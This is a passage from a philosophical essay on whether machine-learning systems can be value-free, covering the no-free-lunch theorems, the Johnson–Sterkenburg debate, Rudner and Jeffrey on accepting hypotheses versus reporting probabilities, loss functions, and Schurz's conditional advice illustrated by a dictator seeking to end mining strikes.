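Many learning programs don't use priors, but they still have to make assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, make this precise. Suppose a machine learns whether each of two documents is genuine or forged, and has to guess the label of a third. An "imitator" gives the third document the same label as the second, and a "contrarian" gives it the opposite label. There are eight possible combinations of correct labels for the three documents.

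| Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 (unseen) | Imitator | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genuine | genuine | genuine | right | wrong |
| genuine | genuine | forged | wrong | right |
| genuine | forged | genuine | wrong | right |
| genuine | forged | forged | right | wrong |
| forged | genuine | genuine | right | wrong |
| forged | genuine | forged | wrong | right |
| forged | forged | genuine | wrong | right |
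| forged | forged | forged | right | wrong |

Each program is right in four of the eight cases. Any other program would also be right in four, because whatever the first two labels are, the third document is genuine in one of the two remaining cases and forged in the other. Wolpert's theorem generalises this result. For common measures of error, every learning program does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible ways the world could be.

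The theorem also applies to the tests used to choose between learning programs. Engineers usually choose by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data and seeing which program predicts it best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) imagines two scientists who choose in different ways from the same set of favourite programs. Each way of choosing is itself a way of learning from data, so by the theorem there is no reason, before any experience, to prefer one scientist's conclusions to the other's. Anyone who trusts cross-validation must therefore be assuming something about which worlds are likely.

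The theorem is easy to overstate. Giving the eight cases equal weight amounts to assuming that somebody labelled the documents by tossing a fair coin. The first two labels then carry no information about the third, so it isn't surprising that nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg calls this assumption question-begging. A weaker version of the theorem doesn't need it, but shows only that every learning program has some situation in which it does badly. The imitator, for example, does badly if the forger started with document 3.

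Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that one assumption, a universal bias towards simplicity, could serve in every interesting domain. They describe a program that, under reasonable assumptions, does well on all compressible problems, meaning those where some short description generates the data. With this bias, a machine that had seen two genuine documents would predict that the third is genuine too, since "all genuine" is the shortest description available. No learner could succeed in a world with no structure, so little is lost by ignoring that case. But how short a description is depends on the language, and with only a few documents the choice of language can change the prediction. The bias towards simplicity is very general and may be a good assumption, but it is still an assumption.

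Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject the conclusion that all learning programs are equally unjustified. In their view, it relies on treating a program as something that takes in only data. Many standard methods also take in a model, a set of candidate answers that the user supplies. One such method, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the known cases. If the set of candidates is simple enough, and the cases come independently from one source, then with enough data the method will very probably choose a candidate nearly as accurate as the best in the set. Mathematicians have proved this without assuming anything else about the source. The proof doesn't guarantee that the best candidate is any good. If the only candidates are "all documents are genuine" and "all documents are forged",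 and half the documents are forged, both candidates will be wrong half the time.

### Johnson's argument

So a machine that learns has to assume something, which is the first step in Johnson's argument against value-free algorithms.

1. Any inference that goes beyond the data needs assumptions that the data don't supply.
2. The best candidates for value-free assumptions are Kuhn's virtues, such as simplicity and consistency with accepted theories.
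3. Nobody can cleanly separate these virtues from social and political values.
4. So any algorithm that learns from data is value-laden.

Johnson calls the assumptions "canons of inductive inference" and includes among them mental shortcuts, Bayes's rule and the parameters of a machine learning program. She takes the third step from Longino, who asked whether any of Kuhn's virtues leads to truth regardless of context. Longino drew up a rival list from feminist writing about science: empirical adequacy, novelty, ontological heterogeneity, mutuality of interaction, applicability to human needs and decentralisation of power. Empirical adequacy, or agreement with observation, is on both lists, but some of the other virtues conflict. Kuhn wanted new theories to fit with accepted ones, whereas novelty favours theories that depart from them. Simplicity, which favours theories with few kinds of thing,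 conflicts with ontological heterogeneity, which means treating different kinds as equally real and important rather than as versions of one standard kind.

Johnson finds two arguments here. In the *justification* version, choosing between the lists requires a reason, and that reason will be political. Feminists favour novelty because established theories have helped to keep women subordinate, and people who favour consistency with those theories accept the status quo. Justifying Kuhn's list by appealing to the virtues on it would be circular. Johnson thinks engineers face the same choice in choosing between a model with a fixed, simple form and a more flexible one. Simplicity favours the first and heterogeneity the second, and in her view engineers will have to decide by considering what the program is for.

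However, there is also an epistemic reason for preferring theories that are consistent with accepted ones. Many accepted theories have survived tests, so a new theory that contradicts them probably contains a mistake, and people can believe this whatever their politics. The reason is weaker in fields where researchers have tested the accepted theories rarely or badly. Longino (1995), in *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues*, claims only that political reasons are the sole reasons for choosing between virtues "in certain theoretical contexts". Johnson's conclusion is about every algorithm that people use on real problems, so she needs a stronger claim than Longino's.

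The *constitutive* version, which is meant to be stronger, holds that even an engineer who cares only about epistemic virtues brings in social values, because what a virtue amounts to in practice depends on the surrounding society. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. By her account, the clinical trials hadn't allowed for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Some twenty years later, research showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson thinks the researchers assumed a single kind of metabolism because they valued simplicity, and that this was the male kind because their society privileged men.

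Simplicity explains why there was one dose but not why it was the men's, since a theory that took women's metabolism as the standard and gave everyone the lower dose would have been just as simple. The researchers' society may explain that choice, as Johnson says, but then simplicity and the social preference are separate influences, even though they worked together. The assumption behind the dose was also false, and data on women's metabolism would have shown this, so an engineer who cared only about truth would have had a reason to collect them.

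The example does show that a rule can have no social content in the abstract and still disadvantage a particular group. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives a case that doesn't involve learning. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, but were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for their classes to start. Alphabetical order isn't racist in itself, and the same rule would have been harmless at a conference registration desk. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, argue more generally that a method can promote values that the people who chose it never had in mind. That is a reason to doubt that a learning program is neutral in effect. Johnson's conclusion requires the further claim that the standards behind the program's design are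 partly social.

### Sterkenburg's reply

In a draft from December 2025, Sterkenburg accepts that learning requires assumptions but doubts that they must be values. They can be beliefs about the subject. Suppose a chemist finds that a sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape. She expects other samples of the salt to do the same because she accepts the mineralogist René Just Haüy's principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. She can build this principle into her prior. She may be mistaken, but she adopts the principle because she thinks it is true, and it doesn't treat any crystal as better than another.

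The historian who uses Beta(10,10) is in the same position as the chemist if she based that prior on her work in other archives. If she chose it because she couldn't bear to think that so many people had died, her motive would be non-epistemic. Her calculation would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a value influenced her.

Sterkenburg next argues that general learning rules have epistemic justifications. Defenders of the Bayesian approach argue that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose money, and that such beliefs are less accurate overall than they could have been. The justification for empirical risk minimisation is its theorem, which also gives engineers a reason to prefer simple sets of candidates, because simplicity makes the guarantee of accuracy possible. Theorists developed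 these arguments without any particular social setting in mind, and an engineer who works in one can still rely on them.

Sterkenburg admits that these justifications aren't entirely pure. The argument from bets looks practical, and the argument from accuracy depends on a measure of accuracy, which truth alone may not determine. The theorem assumes that cases come independently from one source, partly because this makes the mathematics easier. The guarantee concerns the average error, so a program could satisfy it while making most of its errors about women.

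The most important point in the reply is that a lack of epistemic justification for inductive assumptions doesn't mean that moral or political values justify them. Hume argued that no one can justify induction without already relying on it. If he was right, inductive assumptions have no ultimate epistemic justification, and they may just be unjustified. If moral or political values could justify them, those values would solve Hume's problem. But however strongly the historian feels about the victims, her feelings can't make the unchecked reports more likely to be true.

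Johnson anticipates something like this in a footnote, where she suggests that justification has to stop somewhere and that where to stop is a practical decision, which depends on non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg finds this natural, but replies that it presupposes an account of justification on which designers can't avoid making such a decision. Most engineers don't try to justify induction at all, so they never decide where its justification should stop.

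Sterkenburg makes a similar objection to Ravit Dotan, who argued from the no-free-lunch theorem itself. Dotan observed that, without assumptions, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. She argued that virtues such as simplicity could provide a reason only if their justification didn't rely on accuracy, and proposed non-epistemic values as natural candidates. Sterkenburg objects that this overlooks local beliefs about which answers are likely to be accurate for the problem at hand. For example, a belief that forgers seldom work on tax records could guide the choice of hypothesis, and the reason for using it would be accuracy.

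### What happens in practice

Sterkenburg thinks non-epistemic value judgements always enter when engineers build a working machine-learning program. He illustrates this with an early success of neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from postcodes on American mail. Each image was 16 by 16 pixels, and the network had to label it with a digit from 0 to 9.

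Much of the design came from knowledge about shapes. LeCun's team applied the same weights at every position in the image, for two epistemic reasons. A detector for a small feature, such as a short stroke, is likely to be useful all over an image if it is useful in one part. Sharing weights also reduced the number the network had to learn, and the team cited learning theory to explain why fewer free weights should make it more reliable on new digits.

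The team made other choices for practical reasons. They trained the network to reduce the squared error of its outputs rather than the more obvious count of misread digits, because the training method changes the weights in small steps and needs a measure of error that varies smoothly, which a count doesn't. They also had to choose starting weights and a mathematical function for the network's units. Considerations of truth bore on some of these choices but didn't settle them. Sterkenburg borrows the term "epistemically unforced" for such choices, and leaves open whether their practical reasons belong with the ethical and social values Johnson had in mind.

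If practical standards such as cost count as non-epistemic values, the digit reader's design isn't neutral. But it is hard to see how using squared error wrongs anyone. The choice of training data had clearer consequences for people. The digits came from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and the network had trouble with handwriting styles missing from the training set.

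Sterkenburg also concedes that separating the learning algorithm from the rest of the project made his task easier. Choosing an error measure, for instance, is partly a matter of designing the algorithm and partly a matter of deciding what problem to solve. In today's neural networks, even the line between the general learning rule and the assumptions is unclear, because how engineers train a network seems to influence how it generalises.

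Sterkenburg's concessions are about practice, whereas Johnson asked about a superhuman engineer. With unlimited computing power, such an engineer could minimise mistakes directly instead of using squared error. She would still need a prior, but it could be her honest belief. Johnson has therefore not shown that learning from data must be value-laden in principle. Johnson also has a separate argument from inductive risk, about how much evidence to demand before accepting a conclusion. Sterkenburg notes that philosophers generally consider this argument stronger.

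### Which influences are legitimate?

Real engineers have limited abilities and resources, and some influences of values on their work are worse than others. Suppose an admirer of the dictator wants the number of executions to come out low. He gives his program the prior Beta(1,999), which treats nearly all reports of executions as false. After the historians have checked 400 reports and found 300 true, the program still estimates that only 21.5% are true. An engineer who uses squared error because her computer is slow isn't cheating as he is, though a non-epistemic value influences her program too.

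*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* distinguishes five kinds of proposal for telling legitimate from illegitimate influences. *Axiological* proposals allow or forbid particular values, for example by requiring fairness or opposition to racism. They work only among people who agree about those values, and the admirer may sincerely believe he is defending his country against slander. *Consequentialist* proposals allow any value as long as the results are good. In machine learning this usually means the program must still score well on technical measures of performance, but those measures don't help with reports that nobody can check.

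*Functionalist* proposals focus on the role a value plays. The philosopher Heather Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to count directly as reasons for accepting or rejecting a claim. Elizabeth Anderson's rule is that values mustn't drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. Her rule seems to best explain what the admirer did wrong. It can be hard to apply, since an honest historian might also have started with a low estimate, but a critic can at least ask how much evidence would change the program's answer, and whether the author of the prior can defend that amount.

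Under *coordinative* proposals, choices are legitimate if they meet the standards other people expect. If every historian used the same default prior, for instance, readers would know how to interpret the estimates, even if the default was arbitrary. Under *systemic* proposals, legitimacy depends on the whole research community. Longino requires public places for criticism, beliefs that change in response to it, shared standards, and equal intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from political or economic power. In a similar spirit, Johnson herself recommends ethics boards for machine learning, modelled on the review boards that oversee scientific research.

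*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* suggests choosing between such proposals with a test of "contextual adequacy", adapted from Wendy Parker's work on scientific models. A proposal passes if it leads to systems that suit their purpose, their users, the method and the circumstances. The test implies that programs shouldn't be judged by performance scores alone. One recruitment tool, for example, rated the sentiment of job applications, labelling a sentence about being "highly motivated" as positive and one about being interested in a software job as neutral. Labelling sentiment accurately wouldn't make the tool a good way to choose staff, and the tool could disadvantage applicants from some cultural backgrounds.

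A program can also be adequate for a terrible purpose. The deportation scheduler might have accurate data, a sound method and officials who understand its timetables. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* accepts that people sometimes have good reason to reject a purpose outright, but someone has to make that judgement before asking whether a program is adequate.

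## Accepting a conclusion, reporting a probability or giving conditional advice

A historian can give a program sound data and a defensible prior and still get a probability of 0.7 that a certain official ordered a massacre. To tell her whether he ordered it, the program needs a rule for turning 0.7 into a yes or a no. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can settle such a question without making an ethical judgement.

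Rudner thought that earlier critics of value-free science had relied on weak arguments. One was that values influence which topics scientists choose, an argument Weber had already answered. Another was that scientists have prejudices like everyone else, but defenders could reply that a better scientist would avoid them. So Rudner looked for a value judgement in something that even a perfect scientist has to do.

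1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense of "bad".
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought of the problem in this form. His argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what accepting a hypothesis involves. He left it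 to sociologists and psychologists to find out what scientists actually think.

### How sure the machine has to be

Expected utility theory gives an exact version of step 4. Let $p$ be the probability that the official gave the order. A false positive is a yes when he is innocent, and costs $C_{FP}$. A false negative is a no when he is guilty, and costs $C_{FN}$. Correct answers cost nothing. The expected cost of saying yes is then $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and the expected cost of saying no is $p\,C_{FN}$. Saying yes is better when

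$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

$$p > p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

| Cost of a false accusation | Cost of wrongly clearing him | Threshold $p^*$ | Answer at $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | no |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | yes |

If the two errors are equally bad, the machine answers yes. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a false clearance, yes has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and no has an expected loss of 0.7, so the machine answers no. The answer changes from yes to no once a false accusation is more than 7/3 times as bad as a false clearance, even though the documents in the archive are the same.

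Only the ratio of $C_{FP}$ to $C_{FN}$ matters, as with the train scheduler's weights. Little changes if correct answers bring benefits. $C_{FP}$ is then the difference in value between rightly clearing an innocent official and wrongly accusing him, and $C_{FN}$ is the difference in value between rightly accusing a guilty official and wrongly clearing him.

Many programmers would instead tell the machine to give the more probable answer. With two possible answers, this sets the threshold at 0.5, so the machine treats the two errors as equally bad in every such question. As with the timetable that left out deaths, this happens even if the programmer never thought about how bad each error would be.

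A reasonable defence of 0.5 is that always giving the more probable answer gets the most answers right on average, and getting answers right is an epistemic goal. That would justify the threshold in a quiz, but criminal courts demand far more than 0.5 because they care about which errors they make as well as how many. Johnson gives the example of a machine-learning program that tells human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 75% is tolerable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but not if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. She concludes that there is "no such thing as accuracy neat".

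Allowing the machine to say "I don't know" doesn't remove the need for a value judgement. Suppose that a false accusation counts as 9 units of harm, a false clearance as 1, and leaving the question open as 0.5, perhaps because survivors go on waiting for an answer. If the official is guilty with probability 0.7, the machine should leave the question open, since the expected harm is 0.5, compared with 2.7 for accusing and 0.7 for clearing. The same holds for any probability between 0.5 and about 0.94. But if leaving the question open counts as 0.8, the machine should clear the official at a probability of 0.7, so somebody has to decide how bad it is to keep the survivors waiting.

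### Loss functions

For other questions, whose answer is a number, engineers use a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each possible error is. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.4 that the massacre killed 100 people, 0.35 that it killed 200 and 0.25 that it killed 1,000, and it has to report a single figure, $a$.

With squared error, the machine minimises the expected value of $(X-a)^2$, where $X$ is the true death toll and $a$ is the machine's estimate. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $-2(E[X]-a)$, which is zero when $a$ equals the mean, $E[X]$. With absolute error, raising $a$ by 1 adds 1 to the error if the true toll is at or below $a$, and subtracts 1 if the toll is higher. The machine should therefore raise $a$ until at least half the probability lies at or below it, which happens at the median.

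| What an error costs | Figure the machine reports |
|---|---|
| The same for any wrong figure | 100 (the most probable toll) |
| Its size | 200 (the median) |
| The square of its size | 360 (the mean) |
| Its size, with each death missed counting nine times as much as each death wrongly added | 1,000 |

An apologist for the regime could lower the reported figure to 100 without changing the evidence. The last row uses the same fraction as the threshold formula, 9/(9+1), because the machine raises $a$ until at least that much of the probability lies at or below it. Under squared error, the machine reports a toll of 360 even though it gives that toll zero probability.

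People can choose between these functions for practical reasons. The team that trained a network to read postcodes, for example, needed an error measure that varied smoothly. But a practical reason justifies the answer only if it matches what the figure is for. A relief agency ordering supplies for bereaved families might want the mean, because its costs add up over many massacres, but a reader who asks how many people died would probably be surprised to get 360.

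The machine would do better to report all three tolls with their probabilities. A machine that reports only probabilities needs neither a threshold nor a best single figure. On yes-or-no questions, even minimising squared error leads the machine to report a probability. If guilt counts as 1, innocence counts as 0 and the probability of guilt is 0.7, the machine minimises expected squared error by reporting 0.7, whereas it would minimise expected absolute error by reporting 1.

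### Jeffrey's machine

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) agreed with Rudner that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgements. He concluded that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting them.

Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. A sample has tested free of live virus, which gives some probability to the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe. A doctor wants to inoculate a child, and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, and the hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. If a scientist accepts it once and for all, she serves one of them badly. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because then the vet throws away good vaccine. Jeffrey thought she should give both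 the same probability and let each decide what to do.

Suppose a machine puts the probability that the official is guilty at 0.7. A prosecutor may think a wrongful conviction is 99 times worse than a wrongful acquittal, which makes her threshold 0.99. A researcher deciding whether to search another archive may think a missed lead is nine times worse than a wasted week, which makes his threshold 0.1. At 0.7, the prosecutor should not treat the official as guilty, but the researcher should search the archive. A machine that gave only a yes or no would mislead one of them. A machine that gave the probability would be useful to both, and its designer wouldn't have to choose between their thresholds.

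Jeffrey saw "great difficulties" in this proposal, though defenders of neutral machines sometimes cite it as if it settled the matter. It presupposes a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and even a satisfactory theory would be hard to apply. The proposal also bears no resemblance to our ordinary idea of science, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations without adding how probable they are. Jeffrey allowed that these difficulties might be fatal, but argued that they wouldn't make it tenable to say that scientists accept hypotheses.

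Jeffrey also acknowledged that, according to the most influential statisticians of the time, scientists often have no reasonable grounds for giving a hypothesis any numerical probability. For such cases the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, which tells an experimenter to make her greatest possible risk as small as she can. The rule needs no prior probability, but it still requires a judgement of how bad each error would be. A machine that had no probabilities and had to answer yes or no would clear the official if a false accusation was the worse error, and accuse him if it wasn't. Jeffrey called minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because anyone who always follows it acts as if the worst will happen whatever she chooses.

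### Is a probability something the machine accepts?

Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.7 has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is 0.7. This second hypothesis may also be wrong, so she must make a value judgement about whether the evidence for it is strong enough. The same applies if she instead gives a probability that the probability is 0.7.

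Jeffrey considered the objection that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it one of the weightiest, but replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Later defenders have added that being 70% confident is a state, not an act, so it doesn't involve accepting anything. Critics answer that this describes ideal reasoners rather than scientists, who have no precise probabilities in their heads and have to settle on a number. Johnson concedes that computers might come closer to the ideal than people do, but leaves open whether they could do so without relying on values somewhere in the model.

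In *Hypothetical value judgements*, Gerhard Schurz (2024) argues that the regress stops almost at once. Suppose the machine's estimate of 0.7 is uncertain, and its range for the true figure is 0.6 to 0.8. It can report the average or the range, and Schurz thinks that any further uncertainty about the range makes no practical difference. The arithmetic supports him, because the expected costs of yes and no, $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and $p\,C_{FN}$, are both linear in $p$, so averaging over the possible values of $p$ gives the same result as using the average value. A user who prefers to work with the range gets a clear answer if her threshold is 0.5 or 0.9, but a threshold of 0.75 falls inside the range, so she has to decide in some other way.

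Schurz seems right about the regress. But printing "0.7" is an act, even if being 70% confident isn't, and somebody has to decide when the machine has searched enough documents to print it. Another day of searching might change the figure to 0.4, and whether to take that day depends on what will happen to the official in the meantime. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. A machine that advises the public is in a similar position. It could reduce the problem by also printing how far it has searched.

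### Errors on the way to the probability

Heather Douglas has extended Rudner's argument to the steps researchers take before they arrive at a probability. In one of her examples, researchers test whether the toxic chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats, and have to classify borderline lesions as cancerous or harmless. Counting them as cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, while counting them as harmless puts people at risk. So a concern for industry or for public health may influence the probability before anyone reports it.

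Schurz replies that both ways of counting are bad science, and that the researchers should mark the borderline cases and leave them out of the calculation. Leaving them out works less well in an archive. Suppose the official signed 100 papers about prisoners. Forty plainly order killings, 20 plainly don't, and 40 refer only to "special measures". If the machine counts the vague papers as orders to kill, the share of such orders is 80%. If it counts them as harmless, the share is 40%. Leaving them out gives 67%, which is correct only if two-thirds of the vague papers are also orders to kill. That is doubtful, because officials who order massacres have a reason to write vaguely.

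Schurz's more general reply is better. All the errors along the way add to the risk that the final conclusion is wrong, so researchers should report that overall risk and admit where they are guessing. The machine could report a share between 40% and 80%, depending on what "special measures" meant. This range is less satisfying than 67%, but nobody has to decide which error would be worse in order to report it.

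Douglas makes a related point about significance levels, which scientists use to decide when a result is too unlikely to be put down to chance. A stricter level makes them less likely to announce a danger that doesn't exist but more likely to miss a real one. In Schurz's example, one group of 100 rats receives dioxin and another group of 100 doesn't. At the usual 5% level, the result counts as significant only if the cancer rate is at least about 9 percentage points higher in the dioxin group. If dioxin really raised the rate by 15 points, the test would miss this about 15% of the time. Schurz replies that scientists can report the risk of both errors instead of just a pass or fail. With 2,000 rats in each group, they can reduce both risks to far below 0.01%. Historians can't enlarge an archive this way, but they can still report both risks.

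A different objection concerns how a model describes the world. Harvard and Winsberg (2021), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, distinguish endorsing a fact from deciding how to represent something, and argue that representation carries its own risk. A map without footpaths isn't false, but a hiker who relies on it may get hurt. In *Representational Risk Revisited*, they use a simplified economic model of asthma and air purifiers to show how such decisions can lead to harm.

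The machine's designer has to decide what counts as ordering a massacre. The official may have signed a written order, nodded at a meeting, or set a quota that his men could meet only by killing people. The probability that he signed a written order might be 0.7 and the probability that he did at least one of the three 0.95, and both figures could be accurate. A reader who sees only the first figure will think better of the official than one who sees only the second. The machine can print both figures, but not a probability for every possible definition of "ordered".

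Schurz would answer that this is a choice of question. Like Weber, he lets values influence that choice, but he thinks that how best to answer a precisely stated question is a purely epistemic matter. On this view, the figure of 0.7 can be a value-free answer to the question about written orders, but the machine's design still involves value judgements because users rarely ask precise questions. Someone who types "Did he order it?" hasn't chosen between the definitions, so the designer has to choose for her or have the machine ask what she means.

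### How much use such a machine would be

Johnson's final objection is that a machine which only assigned probabilities would be of little use. Most learning programs exist to automate decisions. They classify new cases and act on the result, so they need thresholds. For example, a program that removes false accusations from a website must either remove an accusation or leave it online, however likely it is to be false. So even if Jeffrey's proposal works, it applies to few of the programs in use.

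Some programs stop at an estimate. COMPAS, which many American judges use, scores defendants on their risk of committing another crime. According to its developer's guide, assessing the risk is only the first of five steps, and court staff are responsible for interpreting the score and planning what to do. A judge might use the same score to set bail or to decide who should get help staying out of trouble. Johnson grants that this division of labour looks like what Jeffrey wanted, but she cites research that found such scores sway judges' rulings. If judges just follow a high score, whoever chose the cut-off for "high" has in effect chosen the threshold for the ruling.

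This is a serious practical problem, but partly a problem with judges. A court could require them to write down their threshold before they see the score. Reporting probabilities still seems the best way for a machine to avoid deciding which errors are worse, provided someone else is able and willing to decide.

### "If you want G, do M"

Many people who consult a machine want to know what to do, and a bare probability may not help them. Schurz thinks scientists can give them advice without endorsing their goals. His view descends from Max Weber's, and its central demand is that the justification of scientific knowledge should not depend on fundamental non-epistemic values. A fundamental value, for Schurz, is one that nobody has derived from another value by reasoning about means and ends. Scientists may still derive values from goals that other people supply, as long as they keep the "if".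 In its simplest form the inference is:

1. Under the given conditions, M is a necessary or an optimal means to the end E.
2. Therefore, if someone accepts E as a fundamental value, M is a derived value for them.

The first line is meant to be a factual claim that scientists can test. The second contains a value, but only in a conditional, so a scientist can assert it without caring about E.

M has to be necessary or optimal, not merely sufficient. Knocking a hole in the wall would let fresh air into a room, but it doesn't follow that someone who wants fresh air should do it. Some opening to the outside is necessary, and opening the window is probably optimal.

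Schurz then adds the side effects, S, so the inference reads "M is necessary for E and has the side effects S; therefore, if you accept E, and so consider it worth S, you should do M." The addition is logically redundant. If E requires M, and M always brings S, then anyone who accepts E all things considered has accepted S as well. But most people don't distinguish wanting something in itself from wanting it along with everything it brings, so a list of side effects may change their minds.

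Calling one means the best is an evaluation, because someone has to weigh its drawbacks against those of the others. Schurz therefore adds the weighing as a further condition: if you accept E, and if you weigh the drawbacks in this way, then M is the best means. Where people disagree about the weights, he recommends working out the advice for several sets of values and presenting the results as options.

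Schurz uses Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, as an example of how not to give scientific advice. In December 2020 it declared a hard lockdown against Covid-19 "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". Schurz objects that no set of facts implies such a conclusion, and that the academy hadn't compared the lockdown's benefits with its harms. A year later the academy offered two options, a lockdown for everyone or restrictions only for the unvaccinated, so that people could reject the one it preferred without having to reject the science.

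He applies the same method to uncertain predictions. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a major earthquake in the next few days. Evacuating is equally bad whether or not the earthquake comes, so the threshold is the harm of evacuating divided by the harm of being at home when the earthquake strikes, rather than $p^*$. Seismologists could tell residents, "Leave if you think being caught at home would be more than 20 times as bad as evacuating." A mother with small children might leave at a risk that a farmer with animals to feed would accept. This advice is more helpful than "5%" alone, and it still leaves the decision to each resident.

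Schurz has in mind the earthquake that killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to prison for having given the all-clear beforehand. The experts said they had only described the recent tremors as within the normal range, and another court acquitted them in 2014. Schurz argues that experts who give a categorical all-clear are following Rudner's advice and taking a decision away from the people at risk. This is a little unfair to Rudner, whose argument implies that an all-clear would need extremely strong evidence, because so many people could die if it was wrong. But Schurz is right that Rudner's expert would be choosing a threshold for people who might have chosen differently.

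### Advice to a dictator

Suppose a dictator asks the machine for the most efficient way to end strikes in a mining region. He could raise wages, legalise trade unions or arrest the organisers. Any of them would work, so none is necessary, and the machine needs the weights he gives to their costs. He gives great weight to money and none to the miners' freedom. Its answer is that if he wants the strikes to end and gives no weight to the people he imprisons, arresting the organisers is the best means.

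The reply satisfies Schurz's schema. It may well be true, and a trade unionist could accept it as readily as the dictator. It even supports some criticism of the dictator. If he claims to love his people, the machine can answer that this advice is meant for someone who doesn't. The content of the machine's reply is therefore neutral between the dictator and the miners.

It doesn't follow that answering is neutral. A pharmacist who says "If you want to kill your husband without leaving a trace, use this" hasn't endorsed murder either, but we would still blame her. Answering gives the dictator a plan he lacked and gives the miners nothing. Schurz's demand concerns how scientists justify what they know, and he allows non-epistemic values to govern how people apply that knowledge. So his view doesn't oblige the machine to answer. But it also can't settle whether the machine should answer, and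 the designer needs a non-epistemic reason to justify either helping or refusing.

Schurz's argument for conditional advice also weakens when the person asking is a dictator. He says such advice respects the maturity of the people who use scientific knowledge and strengthens democracy. In L'Aquila, the residents would have weighed the risk that their own houses might collapse, but when the dictator weighs the risk, it is the miners who go to prison. If experts shouldn't make such decisions on behalf of the people affected, it is hard to see why they should help a dictator do so.

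Schurz wants advisers to inform users about all the consequences of the recommended means, but every action has too many consequences to list. Mass arrests may lead to deaths in custody, hungry families, lower coal output and longer queues at the prison gate. If the machine selects the consequences that matter to the dictator, it will mention the coal and leave out the deaths. If it selects those that matter to the miners, the selection rests on a judgement that their concerns belong in an answer to someone who didn't ask about them. Even calling these consequences "side effects" reflects the dictator's point of view, since the arrests themselves are what matter most to the prisoners.

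One possible solution is to follow Schurz's advice and work through several sets of values that reflect the positions of the relevant groups in the population. The machine could add that if the dictator gave a miner's freedom the same weight as his own, he should raise wages. The dictator may deny that striking miners are a relevant group, and the machine can't prove him wrong by studying the strike. Its designer will have to decide whose values to include. Including the miners' values is surely the better choice, but for a moral reason.

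### Machines that act

Conditional advice leaves the listener to supply the goal. Schurz notes that his inference could be rewritten without the "if" by making the goal a second premise: M is necessary for E; E is valuable; therefore M is valuable. He warns that science can't justify the second premise, and that anyone who uses it must mark it as a value assumption. An adviser can leave that premise out. But suppose the dictator connects the machine to the computer system that issues arrest warrants. The advice "If you want the strikes to end, arrest the organisers" doesn't determine whether the machine should issue a warrant. To issue or withhold one, the machine needs something that functions as the missing premise.

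Giving the machine a conditional rule, such as "if the dictator wants E, carry out M", does not remove the value judgement. The rule works for any goal, and in that respect it is as neutral as the advice was. But the advice remains a conditional statement even when the dictator wants E, whereas the rule then leads the police to arrest people. Whoever wrote the rule has treated the dictator's wishes as a sufficient reason to act. Another designer might have required a judge's approval or the miners' consent, and no fact about strikes or arrests shows which design is right.

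Requiring a person to approve a machine's advice before it is acted on may change little in practice. If an official has to approve each arrest a machine recommends, but approves 500 an hour without reading the recommendations, the machine is making the decisions.

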